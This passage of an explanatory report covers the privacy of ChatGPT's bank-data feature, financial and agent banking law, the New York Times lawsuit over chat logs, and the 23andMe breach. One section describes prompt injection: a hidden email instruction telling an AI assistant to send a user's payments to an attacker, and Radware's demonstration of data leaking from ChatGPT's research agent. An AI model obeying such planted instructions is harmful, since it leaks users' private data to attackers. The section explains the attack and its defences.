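| Payday lender | −$310 | She ran out of money recently |
| Overdraft fee | −$35 | She has run out again |

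Several entries are ambiguous on their own but less so together. The donation and the butcher make it likely that she is Muslim. The clinic and the pharmacy suggest that she is having fertility treatment. The lender and the bank fee took more than a sixth of her pay, so she is probably in financial difficulty. She has typed none of this into ChatGPT, but an employer, an insurer or an estranged relative could use any of it to harm her.

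The entries about her relationship are harder to interpret. The lawyer and the apartment could equally mean that she is leaving Daniel or that the couple is adopting a child and looking for a bigger home. A model that guesses wrong could give her advice on life after divorce. She can correct the mistake if she sees it, but not if it only affects which products or suggestions she gets.

In 2022 the European Union's highest court held that data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly can still need the stricter protection given to special categories of data. On that reasoning, much of this statement would qualify. American federal law has no comparable general rule, and OpenAI offers the feature only in the United States.

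### People who did not agree

When one holder of a joint account connects it to ChatGPT, ChatGPT can read the other holder's purchases too, even if that person hasn't agreed. According to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts*, Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at New York University, warned that linking joint or custodial accounts can expose the finances of a spouse or child without their consent.

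Banks generally let either owner of a joint account act alone. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), for example, each owner may obtain any information about the account and give instructions on it. This is sensible for routine payments, but it means one owner's login is probably enough to connect the account to ChatGPT. The rule doesn't require the bank to ask the other owner.

A spouse could always read the statements for a joint account, but reading two years of them takes an evening, while ChatGPT can pick out every unusual payment in seconds. This could be dangerous for a woman who is quietly saving to leave a violent husband. OpenAI and Plaid also receive records of her purchases, and she can't disconnect the bank account from her husband's ChatGPT account or delete his chats.

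A parent who manages a child's savings account can legally consent for the child, but the child lives with the results for longer. By the time she turns 18, conversations about her money may already have been used to train AI models.

OpenAI encourages users to mention other people, giving a loan from the user's parents and rent shared with a partner as examples of useful financial memories. Such disclosures are data externalities, because one person's choice to share data also exposes information about others. OpenAI could make the design fairer by asking both owners before connecting a joint account, or by hiding transactions made with the other owner's card.

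### Leaks through connected tools

Consent also fails when an outsider exploits the connection. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which instructions came from its user. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in a web page or an email for the model to follow, a technique called prompt injection.

Suppose the woman asks ChatGPT whether she can afford a hotel that has emailed her an offer. The email contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to send the recipient's recent payments to an outside address. If the model follows it, the attacker learns about the clinic and the payday loan, while she sees only a helpful answer about the hotel. The attacker could then use those details to write a convincing fake message from her lender.

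This kind of leak requires access to private data, exposure to text written by strangers, and some way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, but an assistant is most useful with all three. ChatGPT can draw on connected accounts in ordinary chats, and OpenAI's instructions for estimating taxes refer to information that ChatGPT retrieves through Gmail or a web browser.

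In September 2025 the security company Radware showed that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent leak personal details. When a user asked the agent to go through a connected inbox containing the email, it sent the details to Radware's server. The transfer ran from OpenAI's computers, so security software on the user's machine could not have detected it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published it.

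Developers now train models to ignore planted instructions. They also scan documents for such instructions and ask users to confirm risky actions. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which it offered first to organisations. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so an attacker's site receives no live request. This kind of defence is stronger than training because it works even if the model follows a planted instruction.

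None of these measures gives complete protection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to be fully solved. Newer models resist it much better, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can have many victims even if very few attacks succeed. Users can lower the risk by disconnecting email and other tools before they ask about money. They can consent to sharing their records with Plaid and OpenAI, but a privacy policy cannot tell them who would receive the records in an attack.

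### The law on financial data

The main federal law on financial privacy is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It requires banks and other financial institutions to protect customers' data, explain how they share it, and let customers opt out before they pass it to unrelated companies. The Act has many exceptions, including one for sharing that the customer requests, so the opt-out doesn't protect someone who connects her own account. Plaid probably counts as a financial institution under the Act. It is less clear whether OpenAI does. The Act covers companies that do a significant amount of financial business, which can include financial advice, but OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a financial adviser.

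Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, gives consumers the right to obtain their account data electronically. It left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which did not issue its rule until October 2024. The rule required banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies she authorised, and it limited what those companies could do with the data.

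The rule required a company to get the customer's express consent after a clear disclosure, and that consent lasted a year at most. The company could collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needed for the service she had asked for. Improving that service counted as part of it, but targeted advertising, selling the data and promoting other products did not. OpenAI could probably have used bank data to improve its finance feature under this rule. It would have been much harder to justify training a general-purpose model on the data on the grounds that she had not changed a setting.

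The rule has never taken effect. Banking groups and Forcht Bank, a Kentucky bank, sued as soon as the CFPB issued it. According to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, the bureau's new leadership asked the court in May 2025 to strike down the rule, then in July asked for a pause instead. In October the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) notes that the rule existed "on paper, but not in practice" when the first deadline passed on 1 April 2026.

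By early August 2026 the CFPB had sent a proposed replacement for its open-banking rule to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). Its contents were not yet public. The biggest dispute is over whether banks may charge companies such as Plaid for access. Experts expected either the banks or the technology companies to sue, depending on the answer (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026). The proposal must also go through public comment before it can become binding.

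Meanwhile, customers can still share their bank data through private contracts between banks and companies such as Plaid, but without the rule's limits on secondary use. This leaves them in much the same position as a patient who moves her records to a service HIPAA doesn't cover.

### The banks and AI agents

ChatGPT's finance feature only reads data, but other AI agents log in as the customer and act for her. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected such agents inside customers' accounts. That month, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank blocks agents that use customers' passwords but still supports sharing through open-banking providers, the kind of connection ChatGPT has through Plaid.

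Citi also bars agents from logging in but allows read-only sharing. Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise. The banks have good reason to worry about security, but they also have money at stake. Albu (2026) noted in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that lenders had told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would cost the banks money, but many customers would welcome it.

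Several banks then rewrote their terms. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, the bank may treat a request from a customer's AI tool as the customer's own, and the tool provider's privacy terms govern the data the tool receives. Customers accept this by continuing to bank online. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require agents to identify themselves and make customers responsible if an agent misreads their instructions or exceeds its authority. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking*, which apply from 14 January 2027, let the bank treat an agent's instructions as authorised until the customer changes their login details or tells the bank to stop. Truist has not yet approved any agent. In November Citi made customers responsible for everything an outside agent does with the access they gave it, even if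 someone has hacked the agent.

### Who bears the loss

If a customer loses money by following ChatGPT's advice, she normally bears the loss. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for their financial decisions, and the bank has done only what she asked.

If OpenAI or Plaid leaks a customer's bank records, the bank will probably refuse responsibility because she told it to share them. JPMorgan Chase requires outside companies that access its customers' accounts to cover losses from a breach, but this requirement protects the bank rather than the customer. She would have to sue the company that leaked the data, and American courts often dismiss such claims when nobody has misused the data yet.

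The rules are most contested when an agent moves money without permission. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports a stolen card or password within two business days, and generally to $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days of her statement. But the Act does not cover transfers by someone she gave her card or password to, unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer use it. The Consumer Bankers Association concluded in a white paper that customers may therefore have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

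That exception was written for people, such as a nephew who borrows a card and spends too much. Lawmakers in 1978 did not consider software that misunderstands an instruction. A hacker who takes over an agent is more like a thief than someone who borrows a card, and federal guidance already treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief has tricked the customer out of her password. Banks can't remove rights under the Act by contract, so clauses like Citi's may not be enforceable when an agent is hacked. According to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), California is now examining whether the banks are shifting these losses unfairly.

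## The New York Times lawsuit and the chats that users had deleted

A company may be unable to keep its promises about data even if it wants to. In 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, in a copyright lawsuit to which those users were not parties.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It argued that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models, and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced the articles. Other newspapers and many authors brought similar cases, which the federal court in Manhattan is now handling together. To show what ChatGPT reproduced, the newspapers needed logs of what users typed and what ChatGPT replied. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, so some of that evidence was disappearing.

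### The order to stop deleting

The newspapers complained about OpenAI's deletion of chats in January 2025. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. But she asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, perhaps with the users' names removed, and OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

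OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but she refused in a second order three days later (Wang, 2025). She repeated an example she had used in January, in which someone finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes his chats. If many people did this, the remaining chats would make the copying look rarer than it was. OpenAI replied that it still had tens of billions of chats, and that the newspapers were only guessing about the deleted ones.

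District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. No doubt some do, but people also delete chats about illnesses, debts and marriages. The judges did not have to believe that infringers were common, because the evidence would have been lost permanently if they had wrongly sided with OpenAI. OpenAI later had to examine a sample of the chats due for deletion, which could have settled the matter, but the result is blacked out in the newspapers' public court filing.

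According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including temporary chats, and most developers who build products on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt, as were business customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data. No plan sold to individuals was exempt, not even the $200-a-month Pro plan.

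OpenAI stored the chats separately and let only a small legal and security team open them. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang told the company at a hearing in May that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public. A few users tried to join the case to object. The court turned them away because they were not parties to the lawsuit, according to *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*. OpenAI argued for users' privacy, but it also had its own reasons to keep the logs from its opponents.

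OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 websites that the newspapers had named, most of them news sites. OpenAI says the stored chats date from April to September 2025.

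OpenAI could therefore erase a chat that a German deleted in June 2025 but had to keep an American's. Keeping it did not break OpenAI's terms, which had always allowed the company to keep data for legal reasons, but few people who pressed "delete" probably expected a newspaper's copyright claim to be one of those reasons. Users' ability to withdraw, one of the conditions of a fair bargain, depended on a court as well as on the company.

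### Twenty million chats for the newspapers

The newspapers received a sample of the logs that OpenAI had routinely kept between December 2022 and November 2024, not those deleted chats. They had proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million. OpenAI began removing identifying details. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about whether the newspapers would get the whole sample or only the chats related to their articles. The following month, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample.

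In an appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) relied on the newspapers' estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of chats might contain their material, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these chats with search terms and withhold the rest. It cited a fraud case in which an appeals court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, from obtaining wiretapped calls without a check on their relevance. It also cited a case about a weight-loss app whose users had confided in its automated coach. The judge in that case ordered a search for relevant chats instead of full disclosure.

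The newspapers' argument that chats reproducing none of their articles were still relevant depended on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts applying the rule consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. A chat that summarises the news in new words may replace the newspaper for a reader, but a search for passages from the articles would miss it. Wang accepted that such chats could be relevant for this reason (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

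This is a good argument for seeing chats about news, but a weaker one for seeing chats about rashes and divorces. The newspapers need the total number of chats to calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, but they could get that from a count.

Stein upheld Wang's decision on 5 January 2026 and let the authors in the related cases have the sample too. He called users' interest in privacy "sincere" but thought three measures protected it: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order that restricts who can see evidence in the case. OpenAI also argued that Wang should have chosen the option that burdened users least, but it could cite no ruling that required this, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

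Stein distinguished the wiretapping case because ChatGPT's users had submitted their messages voluntarily. This difference matters legally, since people on a tapped line do not know that anyone else is listening. But users sent their messages to OpenAI to get an answer, much as a patient speaks voluntarily to her doctor without agreeing to let a newspaper's lawyers read the notes. In Nissenbaum's terms, Stein considered the sender's choice and paid less attention to the change of recipient.

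### The dispute in 2026

In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. These dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), required both sides to agree on a way to protect users' identities.

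In July 2026 the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to sanction it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs when it already held 78 million de-identified chats. They also say that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and that it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample because the originals were gone. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a large scale.

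An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August the company accused the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version of the newspapers' filing, so outsiders cannot judge it properly. If the newspapers are right, OpenAI cited its customers' privacy to withhold the logs from others while it studied some of them itself.

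The copyright question is still open. The Trump administration sided with OpenAI in September (ABC News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). In early November, the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the case could end without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### Removing names and being anonymous

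De-identification removes details that directly identify someone, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. A text is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably work out who wrote it by combining what is left with other information. OpenAI made this point in its appeal, using an example from the Times's own reporting. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names. Two Times reporters traced one of the numbers to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for gardeners in Lilburn, houses sold near her home and several people called Arnold.

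Current software would probably catch the surname, but it has more trouble with details that seem harmless on their own. For example, a user might ask how to stop drinking. The software deletes her name, town and employer, but leaves in that she is a midwife at the only hospital in a ferry port and had twins in March. If a reader can work out which port it is, and the hospital there employs 15 midwives, she is one of 15 people. Roughly one in 14,000 American women of childbearing age has twins in any given month, so the chance that one of the other 14 midwives also had twins that March is about one in 1,000. Anyone at the hospital who read the chat would know who she is and learn about her drinking.

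Identifying details are harder to remove from chats than from a table of patients, where a hospital can delete the occupation column or replace dates of birth with decades. In a chat, these details can appear anywhere, in any wording, and are often the reason for the question. Advice for a midwife with newborn twins, for example, depends on both facts. Software that removes every such detail leaves little useful text, which is roughly what happened with the 19 billion redactions.

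Language models have also made it easier to identify people from anonymized text. After Anthropic published its chatbot's interviews with scientists, with identifying details removed, the computer scientist Tianshi Li (2026) took 24 in which the scientists discussed their published research. A model with web search linked six of the interviews to particular papers. Scientists are unusually easy to identify this way because they publish under their own names, but many other people have also left traces online.

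The risk to any one person in the newspapers' sample is small, because the lawyers and experts who can read it have no interest in individual users and a court could punish them for misusing it. The main danger is a leak, which each new copy of the data makes more likely.

### What courts do with a user's own chats

Most chats that reach a court have the user's name attached. American courts generally treat chats like emails or search histories. An opponent in a civil case can demand the relevant ones, and the police can seize a phone or get a warrant for the company's copy. In October 2025 federal prosecutors cited ChatGPT prompts in their case against a man accused of starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. One was a question about whether a person is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire.

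Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant tried to extend this protection to his exchanges with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors, had lawyers and knew that he was under investigation. On his own initiative, he used Claude to work out possible defences, then gave the results to his lawyers. The FBI seized 31 of the resulting documents from his home.

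In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents from Heppner's chats with Claude. He reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy let the company use his chats for training and disclose them to third parties, including the authorities. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They also did not qualify as "work product", a separate protection for material prepared for litigation, because his lawyers had not asked for them. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if they had.

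A federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded records of her use of ChatGPT. Patti denied the request because people who represent themselves can also claim work-product protection. They lose it if they disclose the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Patti did not think that typing it into ChatGPT counted, and he called such programs "tools, not persons".

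The two decisions can both stand, since Heppner had a lawyer and Warner did not, and neither binds other judges. But Rakoff treated giving information to an AI company as telling a third party, whereas Patti treated it more like writing in a word processor. Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality seems too broad, because email providers also reserve the right to hand messages to the authorities, and lawyers and their clients use email every day without losing privilege. His point about training is harder to answer, because a company that may use someone's defence strategy to build its next product is doing more than storing it.

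### Sam Altman's "AI privilege"

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, Altman compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for 'AI privilege' as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that he wrote that society needed something like "AI privilege". In September he said OpenAI was making this case to policymakers. He wanted exceptions, under which automated systems would look for serious misuse and staff might review threats to someone's life.

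The best precedent for his idea is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court created a privilege for psychotherapy because patients will not speak openly without one. The Court extended it to social workers, partly because poorer people see them instead of psychiatrists. Many people now confide in a chatbot because they cannot afford a professional, and it seems unfair that only those who can pay for one can keep what they say out of court.

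Every legal privilege keeps evidence out of court, so courts create few of them. The privileges for doctors and lawyers come with duties. A lawyer who sells her clients' secrets can lose her licence, and she cannot use their files to develop a product. OpenAI trains on personal chats by default and can change its terms when it likes, as it did for conversations about medical records in November 2026. It would be odd to make courts keep chats confidential when OpenAI itself does not have to.

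An AI privilege could also shield OpenAI. Families who have sued it over suicides rely on chat logs to show how ChatGPT responded. If the privilege belonged to the user, as a patient's does, relatives could probably waive it after the user's death. But in a case like the newspapers', nobody could ask millions of users for permission, so only OpenAI could study the logs. The privilege might not have stopped the order for 20 million chats, though, because American courts have sometimes let litigants see patients' medical records with the names removed.

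Lawmakers could do more for users by limiting what AI companies store and what they may do with it than by creating a legal privilege for chats. The preservation order had no effect on business customers whose chats OpenAI never kept. A privilege would protect people in court but leave them exposed to the company, its contractors and anyone who breaks into its systems.

### Shared chats in search results

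In the summer of 2025, private conversations became public without any court involvement. ChatGPT, Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) and Claude all let users create a link to a chat, usually to show it to a friend or colleague. Google had listed many of the linked pages, so anyone could find them by searching for the start of the link's address and a word such as "therapy".

| Chatbot | Shared chats found | What users had clicked | What changed |
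|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 4,500 in Google (Fast Company, July 2025) | "Share", then a box marked "Make this chat discoverable" | OpenAI removed the box and asked search engines to drop the pages |
| Grok | More than 370,000 (Forbes, August 2025) | "Share", with no warning about search engines | xAI announced nothing at the time |
| Claude | Just under 600 (Forbes, September 2025) | "Share" | Anthropic said it already told search engines to stay away |

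ChatGPT's users had the best protection on paper, because they had to opt in. They had to tick a box, and smaller text beneath it explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. Even so, people published accounts of addiction, abuse and mental illness, some with enough detail to identify them. Some users presumably wanted an audience, but others probably thought "discoverable" meant that the friend with the link could open the chat. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

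Grok's users had no such choice. When they clicked a button to get a link, xAI published the page where search engines could find it. Forbes found medical questions, at least one password and uploaded files among the results. Anthropic said Claude chats appeared in search results because users had posted the links elsewhere on the web. This is plausible, because Google may list a page's address if it finds the link on another site, even when the page's own site has asked Google not to read it.

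OpenAI acted within a day of Fast Company's report. By then a researcher had copied nearly 100,000 of the shared ChatGPT conversations, according to the technology site 404 Media, and users could not delete those copies.

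## The 23andMe breach and bankruptcy

A person who regrets what she told a chatbot can stop using it, but she can't change her DNA, which also contains information about her relatives. The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which Anne Wojcicki co-founded in 2006, has tested more than 15 million people. Customers mail in a saliva sample and learn where their ancestors lived and which illnesses they are prone to. In 2023 a hacker stole data about nearly 7 million of them. In 2025 the company went bankrupt and sold its customer records with the rest of the business.

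Customers had good reasons to take the test. In the transcript of a House Oversight Committee hearing, *Securing Americans’ Genetic Information* (2025), Wojcicki reads a letter from a woman who learned from 23andMe that she carried a BRCA1 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. The woman knew of no family history and was not due for a mammogram until she was 40, but the result led her to have one at 33, and it caught a cancer early. More than 80 per cent of customers agreed to let researchers use their data with their names removed.

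### From 18,222 accounts to seven million people

The hacker used credential stuffing, trying usernames and passwords stolen from other websites that people might have reused. 23andMe said that this had opened about 14,000 accounts. British and Canadian regulators later put the figure at 18,222, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025).

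From those accounts the hacker could see other customers' profiles through DNA Relatives, an optional feature that matches customers who share some of their DNA. Each account with the feature switched on showed 1,500 or 5,000 relatives, depending on the subscription. Between April and September 2023 the hacker copied about 5.5 million of these profiles and another 1.5 million from a related family tree feature. In total the breach affected 6,984,430 people, or about 383 for every account the hacker opened.

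A relative's profile could include a name, birth year, town, photograph, ethnic origin and the proportion of DNA shared with the account holder. The hacker saw more in the accounts they opened directly, including 8,217 customers' health reports. 23andMe says the hacker downloaded the raw DNA data of only four people, but the regulators did not verify that figure.

California's attorney general, who sued in May 2026, explained the spread differently. According to *People v. Chrome Holding Co* (2026), a coding error let the hacker search for anyone who had switched on DNA Relatives, related or not. (Chrome Holding is the name the old company took after the sale.) If this is right, people using the feature could be exposed even if none of their relatives had been careless.

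Customers who had secured their accounts also had data stolen. About 22 per cent of customers used a second login step or signed in through Google or Apple, and the hacker opened none of their accounts. But the hacker could see their profiles through the accounts of genetic matches who had reused passwords. 23andMe had left the second step optional to keep the site easy to use. According to California, it then accused customers of negligently reusing passwords, which was true of at most one in 380 of the people affected.

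These customers had at least agreed to show a profile to their relatives, but the breach also exposed information about people who had not agreed to share anything. The stolen profiles included ancestors' birthplaces and family names, and DNA can identify people who have never taken a test. In 2018 police in California found the serial killer Joseph DeAngelo through distant relatives who had uploaded their DNA to a genealogy website. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that year that a database covering 2 per cent of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in that population. The method that caught DeAngelo could also identify a woman who has given up a child for adoption and does not want to be found.

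### Lists of Jewish and Chinese customers

In October 2023 someone offered the stolen data on a hacker forum for $1 to $10 a profile, sorted by ancestry. In one place, California's complaint describes 1.1 million people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent and hundreds of thousands of Chinese descent, but in another it gives 1.1 million as the total for Jewish and Asian customers together.

Most of these people's friends probably knew their ancestry already, but a list with names and towns lets an antisemite find Jewish strangers. Solove calls this harm aggregation, and it depends on other people's data as well as one's own. Wojcicki testified during the bankruptcy that her email and bank accounts were potentially more sensitive than her genetic information. For one customer considered alone, that may be true, since a thief can do more with a bank login, although she can close a bank account and can't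 change her genes.

23andMe missed several warnings. In July 2023 the hacker logged in to a single account more than a million times in a day and crashed the site. In August someone wrote to the company claiming to have data on 10 million customers. They gave as examples the profiles of Wojcicki and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had both made theirs public. The company dismissed the claim as a hoax.

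California also alleges that 23andMe paid the hacker $400,000 in cryptocurrency to destroy the data, explain the security flaws and provide a cover story that made the breach look less serious. Outsiders can't check whether the hacker destroyed the data. Deleting an account today removes the company's copy but not any copy the hacker sold.

### How one person's sale lowers another's price

In *Too Much Data* (2022), the economists Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues studied how data externalities affect the price of personal data. In their model, a platform tries to estimate each user's characteristics, and one person's record helps to predict another's because their data are correlated. These correlations reveal facts about a person directly, whereas in unravelling a person's refusal to disclose counts against them.

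The platform offers each user a price, which she can take or leave. It gains as its estimates become more accurate, and she loses in proportion to how much she values her privacy. If she refuses, she protects only what the platform could not have learned anyway. The lowest price she will accept is therefore:

price = value of her privacy × (share known if she sells − share known if she refuses)

Suppose two sisters, Mia and Nora, each have data worth $100 to a platform. Mia doesn't mind selling hers and would accept almost nothing. Nora would need $90 to give up her privacy entirely. If their data were unrelated, the platform would pay Nora $90 and she would break even.

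But suppose Mia's data reveals half of what the platform wants to know about Nora. Once Mia sells, Nora loses $45 worth of privacy whatever she does. Refusing would protect only the other half, so she now accepts $45. The platform pays that because the missing half is worth $50 to it. Nora has lost $90 worth of privacy and received $45.

| Share of Nora's data that Mia's reveals | Price Nora accepts | Loss nobody pays her for |
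|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | $0 |
| Half | $45 | $45 |
| Nine tenths | $9 | $81 |
| All | $0 | $90 |

Anyone who saw only the last row might conclude that Nora doesn't care about privacy, when in fact she has none left to protect.

Data sales can also do more harm than good. Suppose Nora would need $400 instead of $90. She now refuses to sell, since the remaining half of her privacy is worth $200 to her and only $50 to the platform. Mia's sale still costs Nora $200. The platform gains $150 from it, $100 for knowing Mia and $50 for knowing half of Nora, so the sale leaves the three $50 worse off in total. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, broadly, shutting down such a market would increase welfare when people who care greatly about privacy have data closely correlated with that of people who don't.

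They also propose a less drastic remedy: users would send their data to a mediator, who would remove anything that reveals information about people who haven't agreed to share. In the example, the platform would learn half of what it wanted to know about Mia, which is worth $50, and nothing about Nora. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, and in the model it can make things worse. Nora gains little by choosing a company with stricter terms if Mia has sold her data to a different one.

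The model assumes that the platform sets the prices and, in its basic version, knows how much each user values privacy. It also assumes that users know how much others have revealed about them. In practice, Nora may not know that Mia took a test. She would then insist on $90, the platform would refuse, and she would still have lost half her privacy.

The basic model also assumes that information about a user never benefits her. But a woman who learns that she carries a BRCA1 mutation can warn her sister, so closing the market for genetic tests could lead to deaths. A mediator would be hard to add to DNA Relatives because the feature works by finding the DNA that people share. A mediator could be more useful where a company needs only general patterns, as in medical research or chatbot training.

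### What regulators and courts imposed

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined 23andMe £2.31 million in June 2025 (ICO, *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data*, 2025). The breach affected 155,592 people in Britain, so the fine came to about £15 per person. The breach affected about twice as many people in Canada, where privacy law did not allow a similar fine (CP24, *Genetic testing firm 23andMe fined millions for failing to protect customer data*).

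The US cases ended in settlements, which the bankrupt company had to pay from its remaining assets. In July 2026, a judge approved $46.75 million for victims (Claims Journal, *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims*, 2026). Split among the roughly 6.4 million people covered by an earlier version of the deal, that would be about $7 each before lawyers' fees. Only those who claimed by 17 February 2026 will share it.

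A week later, 42 attorneys general settled for $18 million. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026) attributes this sum to the limited funds and the many competing claims. California, which was not part of that group, agreed in October to a separate $6 million settlement that still needs the court's approval. The California settlement preserves customers' rights to delete their data and have their samples destroyed, according to Smalley's *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (2026).

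None of this money goes to relatives who were never customers. It also came too late to change how 23andMe protected its customers, because the company had already begun requiring a second login step in November 2023, after the theft.

### The customers as an asset

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, partly because of lawsuits over the breach. Judge Brian Walsh described it as a business centred on highly sensitive personal information, so there was little to sell without the customers' data. According to his opinion in *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri), bidding opened in May at $52 million, and the drug company Regeneron won the auction with $256 million. Wojcicki, who had resigned as chief executive, then offered $305 million through TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit she had set up to buy the company. Regeneron did not raise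 its bid. The final price was about $23 for each of the 13 million remaining customers, although it also covered the brand and the rest of the business.

About 1.9 million customers, or roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the court hearing in June. Leaving an account open does not show that a customer was content with the sale, because many customers rarely log in and some have died.

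More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Most settled or dropped their opposition, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. MedTech Dive reports that these five states argued the sale would break their genetic privacy laws because 23andMe had not asked every customer to opt in.

American bankruptcy law protects customers' data mainly when a company's privacy policy forbids giving it to outsiders. In that case, the company may sell the data only if the sale fits the policy, or if the court appoints a consumer privacy ombudsman and then approves the sale. 23andMe asked the court to rule that it needed no ombudsman. Judge Walsh refused, and the parties eventually agreed to the appointment of Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis.

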